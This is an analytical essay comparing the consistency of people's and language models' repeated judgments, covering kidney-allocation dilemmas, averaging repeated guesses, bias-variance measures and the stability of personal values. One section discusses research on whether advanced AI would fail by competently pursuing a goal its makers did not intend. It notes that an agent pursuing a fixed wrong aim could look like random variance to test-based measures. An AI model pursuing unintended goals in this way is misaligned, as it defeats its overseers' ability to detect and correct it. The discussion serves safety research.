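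Whether a person's answers are noisy or her values have changed matters to anyone training an AI system to decide as she would. If her answers are noisy, the system should learn from all of them together, but if her values have changed, recent answers should count for more. The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the people who were less steady on both measures, the error rate rose over time in three of four comparisons. Drifting values would produce that rise, but so would growing fatigue, which would make later answers noisier and harder to predict.

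### Fourteen pairs put to models sixty times

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar task in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, using 14 pairs of patients from an earlier human study by McElfresh and colleagues. The patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, with only one difference in nine pairs and two or more in the other five. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly all now several generations old.

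Each model worked through all 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1. Every round presented the pairs in the same order and kept only the model's earlier answers from that round in the input. The researchers counted how many of each model's 840 answers differed from its majority choice for the same pair. Across eight models, the share ranged from 0.24% (2 answers) for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% (52 answers) for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper's summary gives 2.98% for GPT-4o, but its results for each pair add up to only about 0.1%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

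As with the fingerprint examiners and the model graders, the changes were concentrated in a few items. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer in all 60 rounds on seven of the pairs. Another pair had two 55-year-olds with the same drinking habits who differed only in that one had two dependents. The model chose the patient without dependents in 65% of rounds, so two rounds would agree on that pair only about 55% of the time. Averaged over all 14 pairs, two rounds agree about 90% of the time.

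The researchers also ran ten rounds at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 2, but these results are hard to interpret. On two of the pairs, most models chose one patient at temperature 1 and the other at both 0 and 2. GPT-4o, for example, always chose the lighter drinker at temperature 1 and always chose the heavier drinker at 0 and 2. Lowering and raising the temperature have opposite effects on randomness, so they should not cause the same complete reversal. The patients' labels may have been swapped in the extra runs.

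### One answer each from many people

Among the people who judged the same 14 pairs, 17.31% of answers went against the majority. Dickerson and colleagues compare this with the models' 0.24% to 6.19% and contrast the variability of human judgment with the determinism of AI. But each person answered each pair only once, so the 17.31% measures variation between people, while the models' figures measure how often one model departs from its own usual answer.

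The human figure cannot show how consistent each person is, because two very different groups of 100 people could produce it. In one group, 83 people would always choose Patient A and 17 would always choose Patient B. In the other, everyone is unsure and chooses Patient A 83% of the time. If asked once, either group would give about 17 answers for Patient B. If asked again, everyone in the first group would repeat their answer, while people in the second would repeat theirs only about 72% of the time.

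Boerstler and colleagues' second study allows the same check on real answers, because it recorded both kinds of variation for the same pairs. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming twenty answers per person.

| Contested pair | Answers against the group's majority | Answers against the person's own dominant choice | Answers by two different people match | Two answers by one person match |
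|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.8% | 14.2% | 53% | About 79% |
| Second | 47.1% | 13.6% | 50% | About 80% |
| Third | 28.1% | 12.1% | 60% | About 82% |

The group split almost evenly on the second pair, so one person's choice would not help predict a stranger's. Yet the average participant chose the same patient 86.4% of the time. Using the group's 47.1% to measure individual inconsistency would overstate that inconsistency more than threefold.

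People also agreed with themselves more than another part of that study suggests. The researchers trained statistical models on people's choices and compared them. Models of one person's different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%, a small difference that the researchers call surprising. But the comparison covered every possible pair, including many on which nearly everyone would agree. The models of different people were also trained on all of each person's sessions rather than one, which makes their estimates less noisy and raises their agreement.

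Dickerson and colleagues respond to the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They say they are testing whether a model's answers match the spread of human opinion, not treating the model as a population, because one deployed model may advise many users. The comparison is sound for that purpose. If 17% of people would give the kidney to Patient B and the model always recommends Patient A, its users will never hear the minority view from it. But a single person who always recommended Patient A would cause the same problem, so the comparison can't show that models are steadier than people.

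### Models beside people who answered repeatedly

The within-person figures are the right ones to compare with the models', though the pairs differed.

| Who answered | Which pairs | Answers per pair | Conditions | Answers against own dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 people (Boerstler and colleagues) | Three easy pairs | Up to 20 | Two weeks, positions shuffled | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| The same people | Three contested pairs | Up to 20 | Two weeks, positions shuffled | 12.1% to 14.2% |
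| 404 people (Keswani and colleagues) | Six pairs, easy to hard | 6 to 10 | Three to five sessions, positions shuffled | 6% to 20% |
| Eight models (Dickerson and colleagues) | 14 pairs, most with one difference | 60 | No memory of earlier rounds, same order each time | 0.2% to 6.2% |

The models' pairs were mostly simple. A rough adjustment for this assumes that people would find the nine pairs with a single difference as easy as the three easy pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, and the other five as hard as the contested ones. They would then go against their own dominant choice on about 5% of all answers, which is more than most of the models but less than Claude 3.5 Haiku. This estimate is well below 17%, though the true figure could be higher or lower because nobody has repeated these 14 pairs with the same people.

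The models also had an easier test than the people, who saw the patients swap sides and their characteristics change order. When Dickerson and colleagues described the patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed on 5 of 14 pairs, GPT-4o's on one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on none. Shuffling the order at random could split a model's answers evenly on such a pair, as it could for Yagubyan's graders. With five such pairs, up to 18% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers could go against its dominant choice, the same share as for people on the hardest pairs. For GPT-4o, one such pair would add at most about 4 percentage points. The models thus differed more from one another in context sensitivity than in sampling noise.

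Reordering the 14 pairs changed which patient Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred in 43% of them, even though swapping the two patients within each pair had no effect. Most of the changes involved patients who differed in number of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preference whether the researchers swapped the patients, reordered the pairs or removed its earlier answers from the input.

Dickerson and colleagues put each of the patient pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study to the models 30 times. The models agreed with people on the easy pairs but often preferred a different patient on the contested ones. The published chart shows the average across models and the spread between them, not how consistent each model was, so it can't be used to compare a single model's consistency with people's on the same pairs.

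### Choosing to toss a coin

Repeated choices can also look inconsistent because the question forces people to pick a side. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving could answer "flip a coin" every time if that option were available, as "inconclusive" is for an unsure fingerprint examiner. Her dominant share would then rise even though her opinion hadn't changed.

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with a coin-flip option. People chose it on pairs of every kind, but models rarely chose it at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most among the models, though still much less than people did. Models also seldom chose other wordings of the option, such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". A model's 60 identical answers therefore don't show that the patients were far apart in priority, because the model may never use the option that would reveal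 a close call.

The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, 30 from each. This made the models choose a coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips were on pairs where the person had made a definite choice. The models also failed to flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to.

A follow-up from August 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite tendency in newer models. It described two patients who were alike except that one had damaged their health by smoking, drinking heavily or taking drugs, and had since stopped. Respondents could give the kidney to either patient or decide randomly. Among people, 67.6% chose the patient with no such history. Models mostly chose to decide randomly, and many of the 19 configurations did so in nearly every response. Models that reasoned before answering chose the patient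 with no such history 9.4% of the time, and the other models did so 24.7% of the time.

The preference remained when the researchers reworded the random option as "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance". They attribute the difference from the earlier experiment to the scenario. The vignette states that both patients have the same prospects after a transplant, which leaves past behaviour as the only reason to prefer one of them. Models rated deciding on that basis as unfair, with an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale of unfairness, compared with 3.9 for people. A model that answers "decide randomly" in all ten sessions is perfectly consistent by the measures used for the other kidney choices, although following its advice would give the kidney to each patient half the time.

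## Averaging repeated guesses from one person or one model

The kidney choices have no correct answers, so repeating them measures only how consistent people and models are. Repeating a question with a known answer, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, can also show how much inconsistency reduces accuracy and whether averaging several guesses recovers some of the lost accuracy.

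Suppose someone answers the same question many times. Her bias is the distance between her average guess and the truth, and every guess shares it. Her guesses also scatter around that average with some variance. The squared error of one guess is then, on average,

squared error = bias² + variance.

Now she guesses twice and takes the average. Both guesses have variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the parts of their errors that can change. It is 1 if the second guess always strays in the same direction and as far as the first, and 0 if the two strays are unrelated. Averaging leaves the bias as it was, because both guesses share it. The changing parts add up to a sum with variance σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², and halving a sum divides its variance by four, so

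variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If each pair of guesses has correlation ρ, the average of n guesses has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which approaches ρσ² as n grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bias is 6 percentage points and σ is 8. A single guess then has an expected squared error of 36 + 64 = 100.

| Correlation ρ | Squared error, average of two guesses | Squared error, average of very many guesses |
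|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The same formula covers a group of people if σ² includes the lasting differences between them. The bias is then the error the whole group shares, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences, which is again the test-retest correlation. Averaging one person's guess with a stranger's lowers the variance by σ²/2, because the two guesses have only the group's bias in common. Averaging it with her own second guess lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/2, which is 1 − ρ times as much, or a fifth as much when ρ is 0.8.

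### Second guesses, immediately and three weeks later

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people online eight general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages. They then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a guess three weeks later about a third as much.

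The best check on this result is *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014). Steegen and colleagues registered their method and analysis before collecting data, then gave the same eight questions, translated into Dutch, to psychology students in Leuven. They also compiled the figures from the original experiment and two earlier attempts to repeat its immediate version. The table gives squared errors in squared percentage points.

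| Experiment | People | Gap | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | 255 | None | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8.5% |
| Vul and Pashler | 173 | 3 weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 17.5% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | 170 | None | 502 | 565 | 484 | 3.6% |
| Banker and McCoy, unpublished | 201 | None | 463 | 509 | 452 | 2.4% |
| Steegen and colleagues | 471 | None | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8.1% |
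| Steegen and colleagues | 140 | 3 weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 9.7% |

Averaging repeated guesses improves accuracy slightly. In the original immediate group, it reduced the root-mean-square error from 23.6 percentage points to 22.5. The gain Banker and McCoy found over the first guess could easily have been due to chance.

The benefit of waiting is less certain. In Vul and Pashler's data, averaging two guesses reduced squared error relative to the first guess by 47 squared points when the second guess was immediate and by 95 when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues found reductions of 48 and 50. When they compared the average with the second guess instead, waiting increased the gain in their data (121 against 73) but not clearly in the original data. They call the evidence mixed. In their experiment, the two groups also came from different pools of students, and those who waited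 had made better first guesses.

Part of the effect is guaranteed by arithmetic. For any two guesses, by anyone,

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (gap between the guesses)²/4.

Unless the guesses are identical, the average's error must therefore be smaller than the mean of the two separate errors. The average isn't always more accurate than the first guess, but it often is. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, give the example of a true value of 40 and a first guess of 25. Any second guess between 25 and 85 makes the average more accurate than the first guess, so guessing higher the second time would almost certainly help.

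The identity can also be used to calculate the typical (root-mean-square) gap between people's first and second guesses, which the averages in the table don't show directly. In Vul and Pashler's data, the gap was 19 points when the second guess was immediate and 23 points when it came three weeks later. In the replication, the gaps were 16 and 19 points. People changed their guesses more after a delay in both experiments, but in the replication the extra change hardly improved the average relative to the first guess.

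### Guesses repeated over weeks

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed a much larger data set of 1.2 million entries in a competition that the Dutch chain Holland Casino ran in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many objects, such as imitation pearls, filled a large transparent container near the entrance, and the visitors with the closest guesses shared €100,000. About 60,000 people a year entered more than once.

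Some guesses were so high that the plain average in 2015 was 224,278, about ten times the true number of 22,186. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where guessing double the true number is as wrong as guessing half of it. On this scale, the average of a person's first two guesses had a squared error 14% to 21% lower than the first guess, depending on the year. Some of this improvement came from learning, because second guesses were better than first ones.

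Time between guesses mattered more clearly here than in the quizzes. People could enter up to five guesses at once. Guesses entered together had a correlation above 0.8, which fell to about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth about 15% of the time when people made them together, and more than 25% after several weeks. Participants' average gain from averaging two guesses, relative to the mean error of those guesses, rose from 16–18% to about 30%. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that the part of the correlation that fades with time halves about every eight days.

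Even so, averaging one person's guesses has a low ceiling. To find it, they split a guess's error into three parts, the group's shared bias, the person's own lasting bias (variance τ²) and noise that changes each time (variance σ²). Averaging endless guesses from one person removes the σ² part only. Averaging T different people divides both τ² and σ² by T. The two methods are equally accurate when (τ² + σ²)/T = τ², so

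T = 1 + σ²/τ².

Averaging each person's guesses in random order, which removed the effect of learning, gave a T between 1.46 and 1.57. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person was thus worth less than averaging one guess from each of two people. With delays long enough for the fading part to disappear, T rose to between 1.75 and 1.99. On those figures, occasion noise made up 43% to 50% of the variance among guesses, and lasting differences between people made up the rest.

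One limitation of these estimates is that participants chose when to guess again and could discuss their guesses with friends in between. Also, only the closest guesses won a prize, so someone entering five numbers at once had a good reason to spread them out. Part of the spread may therefore come from betting strategy.

Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had participants decide three times whether each of 80 pairs of face photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 113 people did all three rounds in a single session, and in another the rounds were spread over three weeks. Averaging a person's own answers improved performance in both experiments, and three answers helped more than two. The delay between rounds did not increase the benefit. Averaging the answers of different people helped more than averaging one person's.

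Carragher and Hancock also describe an earlier experiment that shows why combining one person's repeated judgments can help. Participants judged the same 200 pairs of faces on three consecutive days and scored about 90% each day. They judged 80% to 85% of pairs correctly on both of the first two days, and 75% to 80% correctly on all three. These figures would be 81% and 73% if mistakes fell at random on equally difficult pairs, and both would be 90% if people always missed the same pairs. So most mistakes were not repeated, and a majority vote over the three days would correct any mistake a person made on only one day.

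### Whether a mind draws its guesses from a distribution

Vul and Pashler's result became popular partly because of what it seemed to reveal about the mind. Steegen and colleagues explain that it suggests people represent knowledge as internal probability distributions and answer by sampling from them. On this view, a person asked what share of the world's airports are in the United States has a range of more and less plausible numbers in mind, and each guess is one draw from that range. A language model at a temperature above zero does work this way. For people the evidence is indirect, and several other processes could produce the same gains from averaging.

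If both guesses were draws from one unchanging distribution, they would be equally accurate on average, but in all six groups in the table the second guess was worse, by 4% to 15%. Looking up the answers can't explain this, because it would have made second guesses better. The instruction to give a different guess could explain it, because someone who gives her best estimate first then has to move away from it. In the casino competition, nobody asked for a different number, and second guesses were better by 4% to 13%. In the face experiments, accuracy stayed the same from round to round.

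Averaging a person's two guesses could improve accuracy even without randomness, if she deliberately adjusts the second one. Suppose her only estimate is 80 and the truth is 44. When told to give a different answer, she follows a fixed rule and moves 15 points towards the middle of the scale. Her second guess is 65 and her average is 72.5, which is closer to the truth than 80. If people's first guesses tend to be too extreme, a rule like this would help on most questions.

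Fujisaki and colleagues directly tested the effect of the instruction by asking three groups for a second guess. The first group got no special instruction, the second had to assume that their first guess was off the mark and think of reasons why, and the third had to estimate what people in general would answer. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in squared error compared with the first guess.

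| Instruction for the second guess | First experiment, 8 questions | Second experiment, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 34 | 20 to 64 |
| Assume the first guess was wrong | 20 to 69 | −6 to 51 |
| Estimate what people in general would answer | 29 to 76 | 58 to 136 |

The first experiment used Vul and Pashler's eight questions, and the gain without an instruction may have been zero. In the second, much smaller experiment, the gain without an instruction was clearly positive, so the demand for a different answer can't be the whole explanation. The largest gains came from asking people to take someone else's view. The sampling account can explain this only after the fact, by assuming that the instruction changes which distribution people draw from.

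Van Dolder and van den Assem cite research in which people with a smaller working memory gained more from averaging their own guesses, and in their own data the correlation between a person's guesses faded over weeks. Both findings make sense if the memory of a first guess keeps the second one close to it, but they don't show how people produce a guess once that memory has gone. A person might draw from a stored distribution, or she might work out a new number each time from whichever facts come to mind, such as how many airports she can name. Under either explanation, her guesses would scatter around a personal average, and averaging them would help.

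Averaging one person's guesses can improve accuracy even if the guesses are not samples from a distribution in the person's head. In their short review, *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) attribute the gain to averaging estimates that are "self-generated, nonredundant". The experiments support the claim that a second guess contains some information the first one lacked. It remains plausible that people sample their guesses from such a distribution, but the accuracy of second guesses in the quizzes counts against the simplest version of this idea.

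People also seem to make little use of this information themselves. In their second experiment, Fujisaki and colleagues asked participants for a final answer after two guesses. Confidence rose in all three groups, but the final answer was reliably better than the first guess only in the group that had estimated other people's opinions.

### Averaging many runs of one model

Runs in fresh contexts are independent, so ρ is 0 and averaging n runs divides the variance by n. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the probabilities the model gave to the options across groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change.

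If a model's squared error is 100 and half of that is variance, averaging four runs reduces the error to 62.5, and averaging 32 reduces it to 51.6. Even a thousand runs would leave an error of about 50, because averaging reduces only the variance.

Averaging stops helping sooner for some questions than for others. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight estimates, 30 times each. Some were rough calculations, such as how many units of blood people donate per day (reference answer 40,700). Others asked the models to continue a series of real figures without naming the company, such as estimating Amazon's average share price in 2024 ($184.63) from its prices in earlier years. They also pooled ten runs from each model.

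| Who guessed | Blood donations, one guess | Blood donations, average of 30 | Share price, one guess | Share price, average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% off | 9.4% off | 17.7% off | 15.9% off |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% off | 1.1% off | 25.9% off | 25.6% off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% off | 54.8% off | 22.6% off | 22.6% off |
| All three, ten runs each | 34.6% off | 15.8% off | 16.9% off | 15.0% off |

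Some of Gemini's guesses about blood donations were above the reference answer and some were below. Their errors almost cancelled. Claude's guesses about the share price averaged $143 with a standard deviation of under $7. All thirty were too low, so the error of their average was as large as the average error of a single guess. A user who asked the question five times and saw five similar prices could easily have taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

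The error of an average can never exceed the average error of the guesses that went into it, and the same holds for squared error. The reduction in error that Brenne and Meske describe as consistent across models therefore could not have been negative. Only its size is informative, and on the same question it ranged from 0 to 1.8 percentage points across the three models.

Adding other models helps when their biases differ. The reference answer for the cost of rebuilding the New York subway is $450 billion, and the median guess was $900 billion for GPT-5, $1.05 trillion for Gemini and $278 billion for Claude. Pooling guesses across the models reduced the error from 109.5% for a single guess to 72.1%. It helped much less with Amazon's share price, because all three models typically guessed too low. Pooling can also be less accurate than using the best model alone, if it is already known which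 model is best. The average of thirty guesses from Claude missed the world's average income by 5.8%, and the pooled guesses missed it by 13.0%.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) draws the same distinction for groups of models, using forecasts from 15 models. It defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not spread among the estimates. Gemini's guesses at the subway's cost had a standard deviation of $4.79 trillion, but their average was still off by 403% because the extreme guesses were far too high rather than evenly spread around the answer.

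For numerical estimates, the median of repeated guesses is often more accurate than the average. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, most of them now very old, questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. The average of GPT-3.5's guesses missed by about 1,588 times the true number, evidently because a few guesses were absurd, while the median missed by 0.64 times. For every model, the median was also more accurate than the single answer at temperature zero. The difference was tiny for GPT-4, with errors of 1.00 and 1.04 times the true number, but large for Llama 3.1 70B, with errors of 0.49 and 6.55.

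Chuang and colleagues then had the models predict Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state. None of the models had seen the result in training. The median gave the best forecasts, but these still favoured the Democrats overall. More runs would not have removed this bias, because the median of many answers approaches the model's typical answer.

### How much of a model's error is variance

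*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, January 2026) is about how advanced AI systems might fail, a larger question than accuracy. Many researchers worry that such a system might competently pursue a goal its makers did not intend. It would then make the same kind of mistake each time, so its errors would be mostly bias. A system that acted erratically, without furthering any goal, would make errors that were mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues compare these erratic failures to industrial accidents.

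They measure the balance with what they call error-incoherence, the summed variance across all questions divided by the summed total error. A value of 0 means a model makes the same errors in every run, and a value of 1 means all the error comes from variation between runs, so averaging enough runs would remove it.

For multiple-choice questions, the model gives a probability for each option in at least 30 runs. The bias term measures how far the average of these probabilities is from the correct answer, and the variance term measures how far a typical run is from that average. Both terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Two other ways of splitting the error into bias and variance gave similar patterns. For programming tasks, each run produces a list of the automatic tests that the model's code passed or failed,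 and the researchers compare this list with one in which every test passed.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family reasoned about them. Errors were more incoherent, meaning they contained more variance, on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also split the runs for each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer runs were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. Instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A long run may therefore be a sign that the model is hesitating between answers, rather than a cause of its inconsistency, but the researchers did not test the mechanism.

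The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 models, which share a design but differ in size up to 32 billion parameters, larger versions were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Bias also fell faster than variance with size in small models that the researchers trained to imitate a program searching step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

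Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes steadier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has a bias term of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.04 and 0.06. The large model varies less and makes a quarter of the error, yet its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence can rise as error falls, but readers could still misread "more incoherent" as "more erratic".

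With a pass-or-fail test, the ratio has an even odder property. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the squared error is on average 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives

error-incoherence on one test = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

Incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 50% of the time also goes from 10% to 50% incoherent. A model that fails every time counts as perfectly coherent, even if its code breaks for a different reason in each run. It gets the same score as a model pursuing a wrong goal, though the two behave differently. High incoherence in programming therefore partly reflects tests the model can sometimes pass. This doesn't make the reported trends meaningless, because incoherence over a whole set of tests depends on how the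 failures are distributed across them.

Some of the measured variance also comes from differences in the prompts, not from sampling. For the multiple-choice questions, each run had a different random set of worked examples before the question. Averaging runs that all had the same examples would therefore remove less of the error than the ratio suggests.

Generalizing from exam questions to goals is the hardest step to defend. Bias can only be measured against a correct answer, so for open-ended safety questions, which had none, the researchers could report only how much the answers varied. They also believe that their tasks contained no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what its designers wanted. Where there is such a gap, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. Finding that failures are mostly variance on tasks thought to lack that source of bias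 is therefore weak evidence about a system that learned the wrong goal in training. An agent could also pursue one fixed aim by a different route each time, and a measure based on test results would count its changing results as variance.

The point about long tasks is stronger. A user can average 32 answers to an exam question, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't start again from the same point. The outcome then keeps the variance that averaging would otherwise remove.

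The same share can be roughly estimated for people. If a person's two guesses vary independently around her average, her variance is half the mean squared gap between them. For the models in Brenne and Meske's experiment, the variance is the squared standard deviation across 30 runs, and the squared bias is the squared error of the average.

| Who guessed | Guesses per question | Conditions | Share of squared error due to variance |
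|---|---|---|---|
| 255 people (Vul and Pashler) | 2 | Same sitting, asked for a different guess | 30% |
| 173 people (Vul and Pashler) | 2 | Three weeks apart, asked for a different guess | 45% |
| 471 people (Steegen and colleagues) | 2 | Same sitting, asked for a different guess | 20% |
| 140 people (Steegen and colleagues) | 2 | Three weeks apart, asked for a different guess | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Brenne and Meske) | 30 | No memory of earlier runs | 2% to 96%, median 43% |
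| GPT-5 (Brenne and Meske) | 30 | No memory of earlier runs | 41% to 82%, median 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Brenne and Meske) | 30 | No memory of earlier runs | 16% to over 99%, median 89% |

Each human figure covers all eight quiz questions together and doesn't apply to any single question, because two guesses are too few to separate one person's bias from their noise. The ranges for the models span their eight separate estimates. Brenne and Meske had dropped questions that models could answer from memory, which left problems where guesses vary widely. In people, remembering the first guess lowers the share, and being told to answer differently raises it.

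## Personal values measured over years in people and across contexts in models

Personal values can change over the years, as some participants' priorities may have during the kidney experiments. If someone cares little about tradition at 20 and a great deal about it at 28, the higher score at 28 reflects a real change rather than occasion noise. Psychologists have followed people's values over months and years, and the scores look steady compared with the dilemma ratings that people changed within a week. This is partly because of how researchers calculate the scores.

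### Schwartz's ten values and how researchers measure their stability

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in all cultures share but rank differently. He put them in four groups: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism), self-enhancement (achievement, power), conservation (security, conformity, tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence towards people close to oneself, universalism towards all people and nature).

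In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of what matters to different people, such as being rich or helping others. They rate how similar each person is to them on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The 40-question version covers ten values, with an average of four descriptions per value. Researchers combine a respondent's answers about each value into one score. The order of her ten scores from highest to lowest is her value hierarchy.

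Mean-level stability is the degree to which a group's average score stays the same over time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score 2, 3 and 4 on tradition, and 3, 4 and 5 eight years later. Their average has risen by one point. Researchers often divide such a change by the standard deviation of the scores to get a measure called Cohen's d.

Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. Researchers measure it by correlating earlier scores with later ones, so it is a test-retest correlation over a long gap. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla first score 2, 3 and 4. If each of them later scores a point higher, the correlation is 1. If they instead score 4, 3 and 2, the average is still 3 but the correlation is −1.

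Ipsative (within-person) stability is the degree to which one person's hierarchy of values stays the same over time. Suppose Ana scores 5 on benevolence, 3 on tradition and 2 on power. If she later scores 6, 4 and 3, the correlation between her two hierarchies is 1, although every score rose. If she later scores 2, 4 and 5, power has moved from the bottom to the top and the correlation is −1. If nearly everyone ranks benevolence above power, two strangers' hierarchies will also correlate, so a correlation of 0.6 between Ana's two hierarchies is somewhat weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

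### People followed for months and years

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the questionnaire to 270 people at about ages 20, 24 and 28. The rank-order correlation, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 for the first four years and 0.77 for the next four. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important on average, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation between each person's value hierarchy at the start and end of the period was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four.

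Older adults' values seem to change less. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities highly stable, except that women's conservation values were most stable at 50 and less so afterwards. Children's values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 382 pupils six times over two years, starting at age 10, and found that on average they came to care more about self-enhancement and openness to change.

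Long-term correlations mix occasion noise with real change, but three measurements are enough to separate them roughly. Suppose each score is a person's true value, which may drift, plus noise that is independent each time. Let ρ be the share of the variance that is not noise, and let a and b be the correlations between people's true values over the first and second four years. Noise multiplies every observed correlation by ρ, so the observed figures are ρa and ρb. If later drift is unrelated to earlier drift, the true correlation over all eight years is ab and the observed one is ρab, so

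ρ = (ρa × ρb) / ρab = (0.69 × 0.77) / 0.66 = 0.80.

The 0.66 is the average eight-year correlation across the ten values, from early-adulthood research cited in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023). On a rough estimate, about a fifth of the variance in a value score is occasion noise. The rest of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is real change, with people's true values correlating at about 0.86 over the first four years and 0.96 over the second. These figures are loose because they rely on averages over ten values, but the general pattern fits a mix of noise and real change. Noise alone would lower the eight-year correlation no more than a four-year one, and real change alone would have lowered the eight-year correlation to 0.53.

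The direction of the changes also suggests that they are partly real. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. *The Structure of Value Change*, which combines four longitudinal studies, reports that when a person's values change, compatible ones tend to move together and conflicting ones in opposite directions. Vecchione and colleagues found the same pattern in their young adults, and independent random errors on separate questions would not produce it.

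### Why a scale looks steadier than a single answer

The value scores correlated at 0.69 over four years. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that single dilemma ratings correlated at 0.66 after a week. A value score combines several answers, while a dilemma rating is one answer, so these figures do not show that people judge their values more steadily than dilemmas.

Suppose each answer is a stable part that all the questions on one value share, plus noise that is independent from question to question. If a single answer repeats at correlation r, the stable part makes up r of its variance and noise the other 1 − r. Averaging k answers leaves the stable part alone and divides the noise by k, so the average repeats at

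r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. With ten questions that each repeat at 0.45, it gives 4.5 / 5.05, or about 0.89.

| Questions in the scale | Correlation when people answer again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

Respondents are equally inconsistent in every row. Someone who answers 5, 4, 5 and 4 to the benevolence questions and 4, 5, 4 and 5 a month later has changed all four answers, but her average is 4.5 both times. The formula can also be used to calculate the reliability of a single answer from that of the full score. If a four-question value score has a retest reliability of 0.80 after real change is excluded, one answer has a reliability of 0.80 / (4 − 3 × 0.80), or 0.50. By the field's usual standards, 0.80 indicates a good questionnaire and 0.50 a poor one, though both figures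 describe the same respondents.

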